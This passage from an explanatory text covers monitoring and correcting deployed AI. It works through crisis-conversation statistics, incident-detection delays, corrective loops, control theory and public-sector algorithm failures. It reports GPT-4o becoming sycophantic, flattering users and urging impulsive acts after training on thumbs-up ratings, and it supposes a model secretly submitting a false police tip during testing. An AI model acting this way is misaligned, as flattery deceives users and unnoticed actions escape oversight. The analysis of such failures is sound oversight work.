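The estimate concerns what people wrote, not diagnoses or suicide attempts. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can change the result considerably. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users show real signs of crisis. A detector finds 900 of them and wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, or about 600 people. The company would report 1,500 users, or 0.15%. If it halved the false alarms, the figure would fall to 0.12% even though the users' condition had not changed.

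Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's 0.15% figure to estimate whether chatbots had become safer for Americans who sought support about suicide or self-harm. They multiplied it by the estimated number of weekly chatbot users to get the number of such conversations, then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how many received a response that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
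|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, the number of bad responses rose by two-thirds even though each conversation became much less risky. Someone who looked only at the number of incidents would conclude that chatbots were getting more dangerous, but looking only at the share of bad responses would hide the fact that more people were receiving them.

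The calculation depends heavily on one company's data. Because Mengesha and colleagues kept the 0.15% constant, the threefold rise in conversations reflects only the growing number of users. The improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's tests, which used particularly challenging conversations, so the share of bad responses in ordinary ones may have been lower in both years. Mengesha and colleagues also assumed that other chatbots, including companion apps popular with teenagers, behave like ChatGPT. After allowing for some of the uncertainty, they estimated a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell.

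### Why prevalence does not show causation

Even an exact count of users in crisis would not show how ChatGPT had affected them. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is available at any hour. The 0.15% figure is consistent with ChatGPT causing crises, preventing some of them, or having no effect.

To tell these apart, researchers need to know how the same people would have fared without the chatbot or with a safer version. A company could randomly assign consenting adults to one of two versions that both met its safety standards, then ask about their wellbeing months later. Such a study would probably need very large groups, because suicide attempts are rare, and it would not include people who refused to take part.

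The same difficulty arises in court. Mengesha and colleagues describe wrongful-death lawsuits filed after several people who had confided in chatbots died by suicide. The lawsuits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental health problems. A transcript can show that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer. To decide whether the answer contributed to a death, a court also needs evidence about the person's health, relationships and earlier behaviour, most of which is not in the chat.

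### When nobody notices for two months

An AI company can take a long time to discover an incident, even one caused by its own model. For example, a model could submit a false tip to a police website during an internal test without anyone at the company noticing for two months.

If the police mark the tip as spam, it does little damage, but they are also less likely to find out where it came from, since officers have little reason to ask who sent spam. Finding such a case quickly therefore depends on the company that ran the model. It could, for example, search daily for forms that a model had submitted to outside websites.

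Delays also distort trends. If incidents take two months to find, a chart drawn in August will show too few for July, and the latest months will always look safer than they were. An organisation can correct for this if it records when each incident happened, was discovered and was reported. The date of entry alone is not enough, because an incident may be entered years after it happened. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's latest reports included an October 2022 news story about a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate cameras to follow his estranged wife.

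### Linking use, incidents and outcomes

Much of this uncertainty arises because different organisations hold different parts of the evidence. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in their position paper, *Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, that governments should bring these parts together. In an earlier article, *Safe beyond sale* (2024), Stein and Dunlop distinguish between information about who uses a model, how they use it, and what harm or wider effects follow.

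Comparing incident reports across models requires knowing how often people use each model and for what. Suppose a regulator receives 30 incident reports about Model A, which people used 3 million times, and 10 about Model B, which people used 200,000 times. Model A has more reports, but Model B has a higher rate, with 50 incidents per million uses compared with 10 for Model A. If hospitals use Model B for medical advice while most people use Model A to write emails, the difference may come from the tasks rather than the models. Health records could show whether the patients came to harm.

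Governments already do something similar with other sensitive data. Stein and Dunlop note that Britain's Office for National Statistics regularly receives anonymised payment data from card companies and uses it to track the economy. Linked data would not prove that a model caused an outcome, since the people who choose one model may differ from those who choose another. But evaluators could use the data to find fairer comparisons and decide which ones are worth testing in a trial.

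The main objection is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and political views, and Stein and Dunlop accept that government scanning of these conversations limits political freedom, especially where governments are becoming more authoritarian. Some companies already scan chats to find and close the accounts of state-backed hackers, and a government could use the same methods to find its critics. Monitoring could also undercount crises, because some people in crisis would stop mentioning suicide if they believed officials might read their messages.

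Removing identities reduces this danger, but researchers can't match a conversation with a later hospital visit without some way to identify the person. They could instead compare totals, such as chatbot use and emergency admissions by region and month. This avoids matching individual records, but researchers could mistake the effect of a new crisis line in one region for an effect of the chatbot. They could also ask volunteers for permission to link their chats to their health records. This respects people's choices, but the most distressed or distrustful people may be the least likely to agree.

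Stein and Dunlop also mention that usage monitoring could be limited to high-risk industries and to businesses that run autonomous AI agents. This would leave private conversations unmonitored and still cover hospitals and power companies, but it would miss conversations in which someone might gradually come to depend on a chatbot.

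## What turns a warning into a correction?

Complaints, logs and error rates can show that an AI system is doing harm, but they don't stop it. Someone with the power to change something has to receive the warning and act in time. Setting up a corrective loop means assigning these jobs in advance, so the response doesn't depend on who happens to notice the problem.

### The parts of the loop

A complete loop has six parts, shown here for a hospital whose staff may have stopped answering its deterioration alerts.

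| Part | At the hospital | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A measure | The share of alerts that staff answer within an hour | Nobody sees that staff have stopped responding |
| A limit agreed beforehand | Below half for two weeks in a row | The share slides from 70% to 40% while managers debate whether it is low enough to matter |
| A named person with authority | The deputy chief physician | Clinicians leave the problem to IT staff, who leave it to clinicians |
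| A set of possible actions | Silence repeat alerts, raise the threshold or switch the system off | The physician finds the cause but has to wait for a committee that meets every three months |
| A deadline | Ten working days | The investigation stays open while patients go without help |
| A check that the action worked | A month later, a nurse manager reviews response rates and unexpected collapses | The hospital closes the case, although silencing repeat alerts has hidden patients who were getting worse |

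Agreeing on the limit beforehand helps because people who have bought or built a system can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad figure.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes a warning that nobody had to act on. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea lapsed for months, until news emerged of severe effects on some users.

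The colleagues had a point that unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more, but that was a reason to run a better study or to try the reminder on some users. If one person had been responsible for making the decision by a deadline, OpenAI would have had to choose.

### Setting a trigger

As with the statistical alarms described earlier, the right limit for a trigger depends on how bad false alarms are compared with delays.

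Suppose a system develops a fault once every two years on average, and investigating a false alarm costs $2,000 in staff time. The hospital can choose from three limits. The last two columns give the total yearly cost of false alarms and delay for faults that do $1,000 and $30,000 of harm a week, respectively.

| Limit | False alarms a year | Weeks to notice a fault | Yearly cost, mild fault | Yearly cost, serious fault |
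|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 1 | $24,500 | $39,000 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | $7,500 | $51,000 |
| High | 0.5 | 8 | $5,000 | $121,000 |

With the medium limit, for example, three false alarms a year cost $6,000. A serious fault that goes unnoticed for three weeks costs $90,000, or an average of $45,000 a year if it happens every other year. The cheapest limit is the high one for the mild fault and the low one for the serious fault.

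Every limit implies a price on harm to patients, though many people dislike setting one. A hospital that chooses the high limit over the low one is acting as if an undetected fault costs less than about $6,600 a week. If the hospital writes that figure down, others can challenge it.

When a failure can kill someone, the first death in which the system may have played a part should be enough to trigger an investigation, and so should a near miss that could have been fatal. Waiting for a pattern allows more deaths. If a fault kills one patient every ten weeks on average, a rule that requires three deaths will take about 30 weeks to trigger an investigation. Many early investigations will find that the system was not at fault, but each does little harm compared with another death.

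A rule to investigate after a single case has to be specific, however, because some of a large chatbot's users die every day for unrelated reasons. The company could, for example, investigate every death it learns of in which the person had discussed suicide with the chatbot.

### Choosing an action

The possible responses range from mild to drastic, and each suits a different diagnosis.

| Action | When it fits | Example |
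|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The cause is unknown | Alerts double overnight |
| Warn users | Users can work around a known fault | An AI scribe confuses two drug names |
| Adjust thresholds | The model ranks cases well but flags too many or too few | Nurses receive more alerts than they can answer |
| Restrict use | The system fails only for certain people or tasks | An X-ray model misreads images from one scanner |
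| Retrain | Inputs now relate to outcomes differently, and sound new data exist | A new virus causes familiar symptoms |
| Restore the previous version | The trouble began with an update | A chatbot starts flattering its users |
| Suspend | Serious harm is plausible and the cause is still unclear | A patient dies after a wrong dose recommendation |
| Withdraw | The harm outweighs the benefit and nobody can repair the system | A fraud model does no better than random checks |
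| Compensate | People have already lost something | An office repays benefits it wrongly stopped |

Compensation usually accompanies another action, since repairing the software does nothing for the people it has already harmed.

Cheap actions can be justified with less evidence than expensive ones. For the fault that does $30,000 of harm a week, a $2,000 investigation that would bring the repair forward by a week is worth doing whenever the chance that the fault is real is above about 7%. If suspending the system for that week costs $18,000 in extra manual work, suspension is worth it only when the chance is above 60%. The hospital can therefore start investigating on a suspicion and suspend the system if the evidence gets stronger.

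Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, separates temporary interventions from lasting changes to a system. In one example, software warns a plant operator to replace a pump because its pressure fluctuates. The operator can reject the warning or raise the threshold for this one case. The operator can also check whether the higher threshold would still have produced past warnings that proved correct, which is a sensible test to run before making it permanent. If people have to step in repeatedly, Herrmann argues, the organisation should reconfigure or replace the system.

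Many faults lie outside the model, in workflow or policy. One way to find them is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if the model's output had been correct. Suppose a benefits office stops paying claimants as soon as software selects them for a check, and each check takes six weeks. Better software would select fewer honest people, but those it selected would still go six weeks without money. The office could end that harm without changing the software by continuing to pay claimants until the check is finished.

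Clinicians in the Kenyan trial ignored many valid alerts. If they did so because they lacked time or medicines, a more accurate model would do little for their patients. Retraining can even make matters worse when use of the system has changed the records it is retrained on.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's correction of an April 2025 ChatGPT update is one of the best documented for a general-purpose chatbot. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

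The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

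Most of the evidence before launch was favourable. The model did well on OpenAI's *offline* tests, which use a fixed set of messages. The company also ran an *A/B test*, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back each day.

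OpenAI reports that some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found the model too keen to validate users and set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the model because the user data looked good. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its guidelines discouraged the behaviour and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

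OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to act, and that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker who claimed to have extracted the old prompt said it included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". On Monday the company started restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

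The correction was fast because OpenAI could change the prompt within hours and had an older model ready to restore. But the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

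The March version had also shown signs of trouble before the April launch. In March, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human had. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. After the April complaints, OpenAI quickly reversed one update, but the older problem remained in the model that hundreds of millions of people used.

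OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Simon Willison, an independent developer, found that statement thin, but he compared OpenAI's longer account of 2 May to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). In the longer account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates. It also said that concerns about a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when the A/B results were good. That last promise matters most, because it gives the testers' judgement some force.

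### Did the correction work?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it checked its longer-term fix for sycophancy, which was to grade responses for sycophancy and use the grades as a reward signal in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model's sycophancy score on offline tests was 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

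These are large improvements, but the company trained the model to score well on sycophancy and then reported those scores. An outside test supports the direction of the change more than its size. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app flattered users less and challenged them more than GPT-4o, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. When the researchers tested GPT-5 through the interface for software developers, they found the opposite of what another team had found two months earlier. A model that passes a check may therefore need another one two months later.

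In October OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Commercial pressure worked against such changes. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and the head of ChatGPT told staff that month that the safer model wasn't connecting with people. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI was still trying to increase daily return visits, a measure that had helped the April update win approval.

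Users do not always reward flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of economic decisions, some with a chatbot's advice. Participants found a version instructed to be more sycophantic less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Replies from 102 other models to opening messages showed no trend towards more sycophancy over time. The ordinary version's advice, although sycophantic, brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together.

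This is good evidence that companies can make chatbots both honest and popular, but weaker evidence about the people harmed in 2025, whose conversations went on for weeks. An average over short tasks could easily miss severe effects on a few vulnerable users.

### Correction as a control problem

Engineers call the mathematical theory of corrective loops *control theory*. A thermostat, the usual example, measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and turns the heating on or off. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) borrow the word "control" in *The Singapore Consensus*, an agenda for AI safety research, to describe monitoring an AI system after its release and intervening where needed.

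Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, applies the theory to the whole socio-technical system. The *state*, x, covers the model, its data, its interface and the habits of the people who use it. The state changes from one period to the next:

x_(t+1) = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)

Here u is whatever the organisation does to intervene, and w is everything outside its control, such as new kinds of patients. The function f describes how the system responds. Nobody sees the state directly, only a set of measurements, y:

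y_t = h(x_t) + v_t

The function h determines which aspects of the state the measurements pick up, and v stands for noise, biased samples and late reports.

The organisation sets a limit for each measurement. One measure in the framework, *autonomy preservation*, is the share of decisions that a person meaningfully reviewed or could override or contest, with an illustrative minimum of 80%. Another is how far the model's predictions for each group of people have moved from a baseline. When a measurement crosses its limit, the organisation looks for the smallest intervention that will bring the system back within it, weighting each option by its cost.

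Some interventions are fast and automatic, such as sending uncertain cases to a person. Slower ones, such as retraining, need approval from a governance board. The framework also has a council that represents affected people and an officer who handles appeals. In an emergency-room example, a triage model becomes less accurate for one group of patients while staff increasingly rely on it. The board restores part of an earlier version, sends more uncertain cases to staff and orders retraining with more data on that group.

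The framework's main strength is that it requires a measure, a limit and a safeguard for every value an organisation says it holds. A hospital that promised "fairness" would have to state how large a difference in error rates it would tolerate. Basir describes the mathematics as illustrative and does not claim that the loop will stabilise. The framework has not yet been tested in real deployments.

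Many of the social conditions in such trials will be hard to observe, unlike the temperature a thermostat measures. A company can count how often people use a chatbot, but not how often it has replaced a friend. Choosing the smallest sufficient intervention also requires knowing f, which includes how people will react. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then reversed the decision within 24 hours because paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Restoring or replacing a model also doesn't return people's attitudes to what they were before they used it.

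People also disagree about what the limits should protect. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's responses to people in distress were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Consulting more psychiatrists won't settle a disagreement about whether a chatbot should ever act as a friend, but the equations treat such disagreements as noise around a true value, which more measurements would average out. Someone has to decide, and the people affected can reasonably ask for a say.

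Delay is another difficulty. Suppose a hospital wants 100 alerts a day but has been getting 140. It adjusts the alert threshold each week using week-old figures, which don't reflect the last adjustment. The table compares correcting the whole gap each time with correcting half of it.

| Week | Alerts a day, correcting the whole gap | Alerts a day, correcting half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 140 |
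| 2 | 100 | 120 |
| 3 | 60 | 100 |
| 4 | 60 | 90 |
| 5 | 100 | 90 |
| 6 | 140 | 95 |
| 7 | 140 | 100 |

The hospital that corrects the whole gap reaches its target in week two, but then acts on the old figure and overshoots. Its figure then swings between 60 and 140 indefinitely. The more cautious hospital soon settles close to 100. Waiting to see the effect of each change before making another would also work, if the fault is mild enough to allow the wait.

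A correction can cause a new problem as well as go too far. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that readily give way to users also tend to accept new information from reliable sources. Training a model to resist users may therefore make it stubborn when the user is right. A company that measured only sycophancy would record this as a success, so the researchers recommend also testing whether the model still changes its answer when it should.

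### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Thumbs-up ratings were a fairly good sign of a helpful answer until OpenAI trained GPT-4o to get them, and the model learned to do so through flattery as well as helpfulness.

People respond to targets in similar ways. If nobody reviews 300 of a hospital's 1,000 AI decisions, its autonomy score is 70%, below the required 80%. The hospital could add a "reviewed" button, which hurried staff press for 150 of the 300 without reading them. The recorded score would rise to 85%, but no patient would be safer. Basir's definition requires *meaningful* review, but software can count clicks far more easily than it can detect whether someone thought about a case.

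An organisation can limit this by keeping a measure that nobody is trained or rewarded to improve. The hospital could ask an outside clinician to re-examine a random sample of the decisions marked as reviewed and count the errors the reviewers missed. If the autonomy score rises but the number of errors doesn't fall, the review has probably become a formality.

### When the vendor and the deployer are separate

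OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update in days because it both trained the model and ran ChatGPT. A hospital that buys an AI system usually cannot do this. It can pause the alerts, as the University of Michigan did with Epic's sepsis model, or change the alert threshold or the nurses' routine. Only the vendor can retrain the model or see whether other hospitals have reported the same fault. A hospital that finds a problem may therefore have to either tolerate it or switch the whole system off.

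A vendor's correction can also cause trouble for its customers. After users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier" in ChatGPT and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer about to launch a product built on GPT-5 worried that the model was changing again. If a vendor changed a model that a hospital was using, the hospital's baseline might no longer describe that model.

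A correction sometimes doesn't reach people who use the model through another company's product. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, it left the model available to developers, whose customers could go on using it, perhaps without knowing which model they were talking to. Keeping the model available spares these businesses a sudden disruption, but each must then decide whether the reasons for retiring it apply to its own users.

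Hospitals have begun asking what vendors owe them after launch. In *‘AI is a living organism’*, Dyrda (2026) discusses this with the chief medical information officers of Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians. For warnings to lead to corrections, a hospital needs notice of every update and of faults found elsewhere, a record of which version handled each case, and a deadline for the vendor to respond to serious faults.

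A hospital's right to refuse updates, or to go back to an earlier version, is harder to settle. It protects the hospital from a bad update, but a vendor with 30 versions in use will be slower to repair a dangerous fault in all of them. A reasonable compromise is to let hospitals delay ordinary updates for testing, but not urgent safety repairs. For medical devices, a vendor may also need a regulator's approval for a change unless the regulator gave permission in advance.

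The people affected usually have no contract with the supplier and no access to the system. If software wrongly stops a claimant's benefit, the benefits office may blame the supplier, and the supplier may reply that the office made the decision. The claimant shouldn't have to work out who is right. The office can take the complaint, restore the payment and compensate the claimant, then recover the cost from the supplier if the software was at fault.

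When neither organisation responds, people can turn to the courts or to public officials. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). In October, eight states sued the company. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and will keep improving them. The states sued almost 18 months after the company withdrew the GPT-4o update, so any ruling will come far too late to protect the people who used ChatGPT while the update was live.

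## Why have clear warnings gone unheeded in public services?

Harm can go uncorrected even when a clear warning reaches people with the power to act. The Australian and Dutch governments kept demanding money from benefit recipients for years after government lawyers had objected. Amsterdam, by contrast, stopped an AI pilot within months.

| | Robodebt (Australia) | Childcare benefits (Netherlands) | Smart Check (Amsterdam) |
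|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Calculated debts from averaged income | Scored claims for risk of error | Scored welfare applications for investigation |
| Early warnings | Government lawyers in 2014, tribunal rulings from 2017 | An internal lawyer and the national ombudsman in 2017 | Benefit recipients and the city's own tests in 2022 |
| Who received them | Two departments and, in 2015, two ministers | Senior tax officials and the government | The project team and city leaders |
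| Response | Continued until November 2019 | No general compensation until after the scandal broke in 2019 | Changed the model, ran a pilot, then stopped in November 2023 |
| Redress | Settlements in 2021 and 2025 | More than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 | None known |

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had supposedly overpaid. The scheme applied a fixed rule and involved no machine learning. Its software took a person's income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

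This *income averaging* is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging gives an income of $500 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the software calculates that the student was overpaid $200 each fortnight on benefits, or $2,600 in all, even though the student reported everything correctly.

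People who received a letter about a discrepancy had to explain it. If they didn't, the department decided they owed a debt, which it could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement, writes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this.

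The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might conflict with the law, which required officials to use people's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later mentioned neither this nor averaging, and it falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the scheme as the largest part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

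*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, says the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled against the scheme's use of income averaging, and similar rulings followed. The Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted in the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department neither changed its method nor appealed. An appeal would have taken the cases to a higher level of the tribunal, where they would have become public.

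The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, the same month recipients began a group lawsuit. It settled the suit for about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission, which reported in 2023, uncovered thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had not seen. The lawyers used them to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government settled again in 2025, before a court ruled on the allegation.

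In June 2026 Beach approved the new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The broadcaster SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered, fewer than a third of those who received unlawful debts. After the litigation funder's commission, the compensation averages about A$3,500 per registered person. People from whom the government collected money can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without evidence, or claim more by documenting their losses. The last payments are due in July 2028, almost nine years after the government abandoned the method.

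### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit claims by their risk of being inaccurate. Officials then examined the highest-scoring claims, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were falsely accused of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

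The Dutch privacy regulator found that the tax authority had discriminated in how it handled data about nationality. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that in May 2018 the authority's records still listed a second nationality for more than 1.4 million people, which it should have removed in 2014. The regulator later fined the authority €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

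Much of the harm, however, came from how the authority treated families after they had been selected. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of a year's childcare costs, the authority could demand back the whole year's benefit. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

An invented example shows why the harm can't be divided neatly between the model and the rule. Suppose the authority checks enough families each year to find 300 that each received €10,000 in benefits and have €200 of unproven costs. Families with dual nationality make up 60% of the 300 if the model selects whom to check, and 20% if the authority selects at random. The table shows the total the authority demands from families with dual nationality.

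| | Repay the whole benefit | Repay only the unproven €200 |
|---|---|---|
| The model selects families | €1,800,000 | €36,000 |
| The authority selects at random | €600,000 | €12,000 |

Replacing the model would remove two-thirds of the €1.8 million, and softening the rule would remove 98%. These shares add up to more than 100% because each €10,000 demand required both a selection and a harsh rule. The rule affects how much harm is done. The model mainly affects which families suffer, because selecting them at random would leave the total for all 300 families at €3 million.

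From 2016, civil servants adjusted the model so that parents who were single, poor or of foreign nationality received higher risk scores, according to a parliamentary report cited in The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*. The technology news site BTW Media reports that one parliamentary inquiry found violations of basic principles of the rule of law, and that a second placed the scandal in a longer history of increasingly harsh fraud policy and blamed government, parliament and the courts.

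The authority received warnings well before the scandal broke. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, then one of its lawyers, advised in an internal memo that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. That August the national ombudsman published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Fair play, not power play"), a report that criticised the authority's harsh treatment of 232 families and called for compensation. The authority did not compensate the families at the time. A benefits fraud in 2013 had put politicians under pressure to be strict, and the Council of State was still upholding the all-or-nothing rule.

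By the end of 2023, about 69,500 parents had applied for redress, according to the Dutch government's official publications site, Officiële Bekendmakingen. The government reported in answers published by the senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026), that it had completed nearly all the main assessments by December 2025 and had paid more than €1.7 billion. The average payment was about €40,400 per recognised parent, which implies about 42,000 recognised parents.

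Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC into the compensation of parents. Its seven sources, who had worked closely on the assessments, said the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each at least €30,000. If they are right, nearly half the recognised parents were not victims, and at least €600 million went to the wrong people. Senior officials and politicians had ignored several internal warnings about this, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims.

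Palmen, now the junior minister responsible for redress, told parliament in September 2026 that one foundation was handling about 300 claims for additional compensation a month, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Palmen said it needed to handle at least 675 a month to meet the government's target for the end of 2027. At the current pace, more than 5,000 parents would still be waiting then.

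Money also does not undo every harm. Some affected families had children taken into care. The government promised to review all these cases but is not doing so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). In November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about the ruling.

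### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam started work on Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer welfare applicants while finding a larger share of faulty applications. The model scored each application using 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

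In 2022 Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model on about 11 months of recent applications. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports, gives four measures of bias for this first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
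|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the fourth. The figures imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of the others were classed as worth investigating in the data. When these rates differ, even a perfect model would flag the two groups at different rates, so no model can be fair by all four measures. The rates may also reflect the prejudices of the people who classified the applications.

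The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team retrained it, gave less weight to non-Western applicants' faulty applications and more to their sound ones, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap almost disappeared. But the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this difference grew.

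The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

In 2023 the retrained model screened nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, but was barely better at picking out faulty applications. It was now also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

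Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have prevented the extra investigations, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias had reversed.

Chance may explain some of the reversal. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a gap of 22% or more would appear in about 8% of such pilots even if the model were unbiased. Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human review alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening. If it did, the city had to compare the model with caseworkers' earlier results, and a change in who applied could have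 affected the comparison.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, says the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. The team wanted about another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Did the monitoring work, or should the project never have begun?

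Amsterdam set out in advance what the model had to achieve, tested it on real applications and stopped when it fell short. The uncertainty about bias does not make that decision unreasonable, because a model that had not clearly outperformed caseworkers offered little benefit to justify the risk of discrimination.

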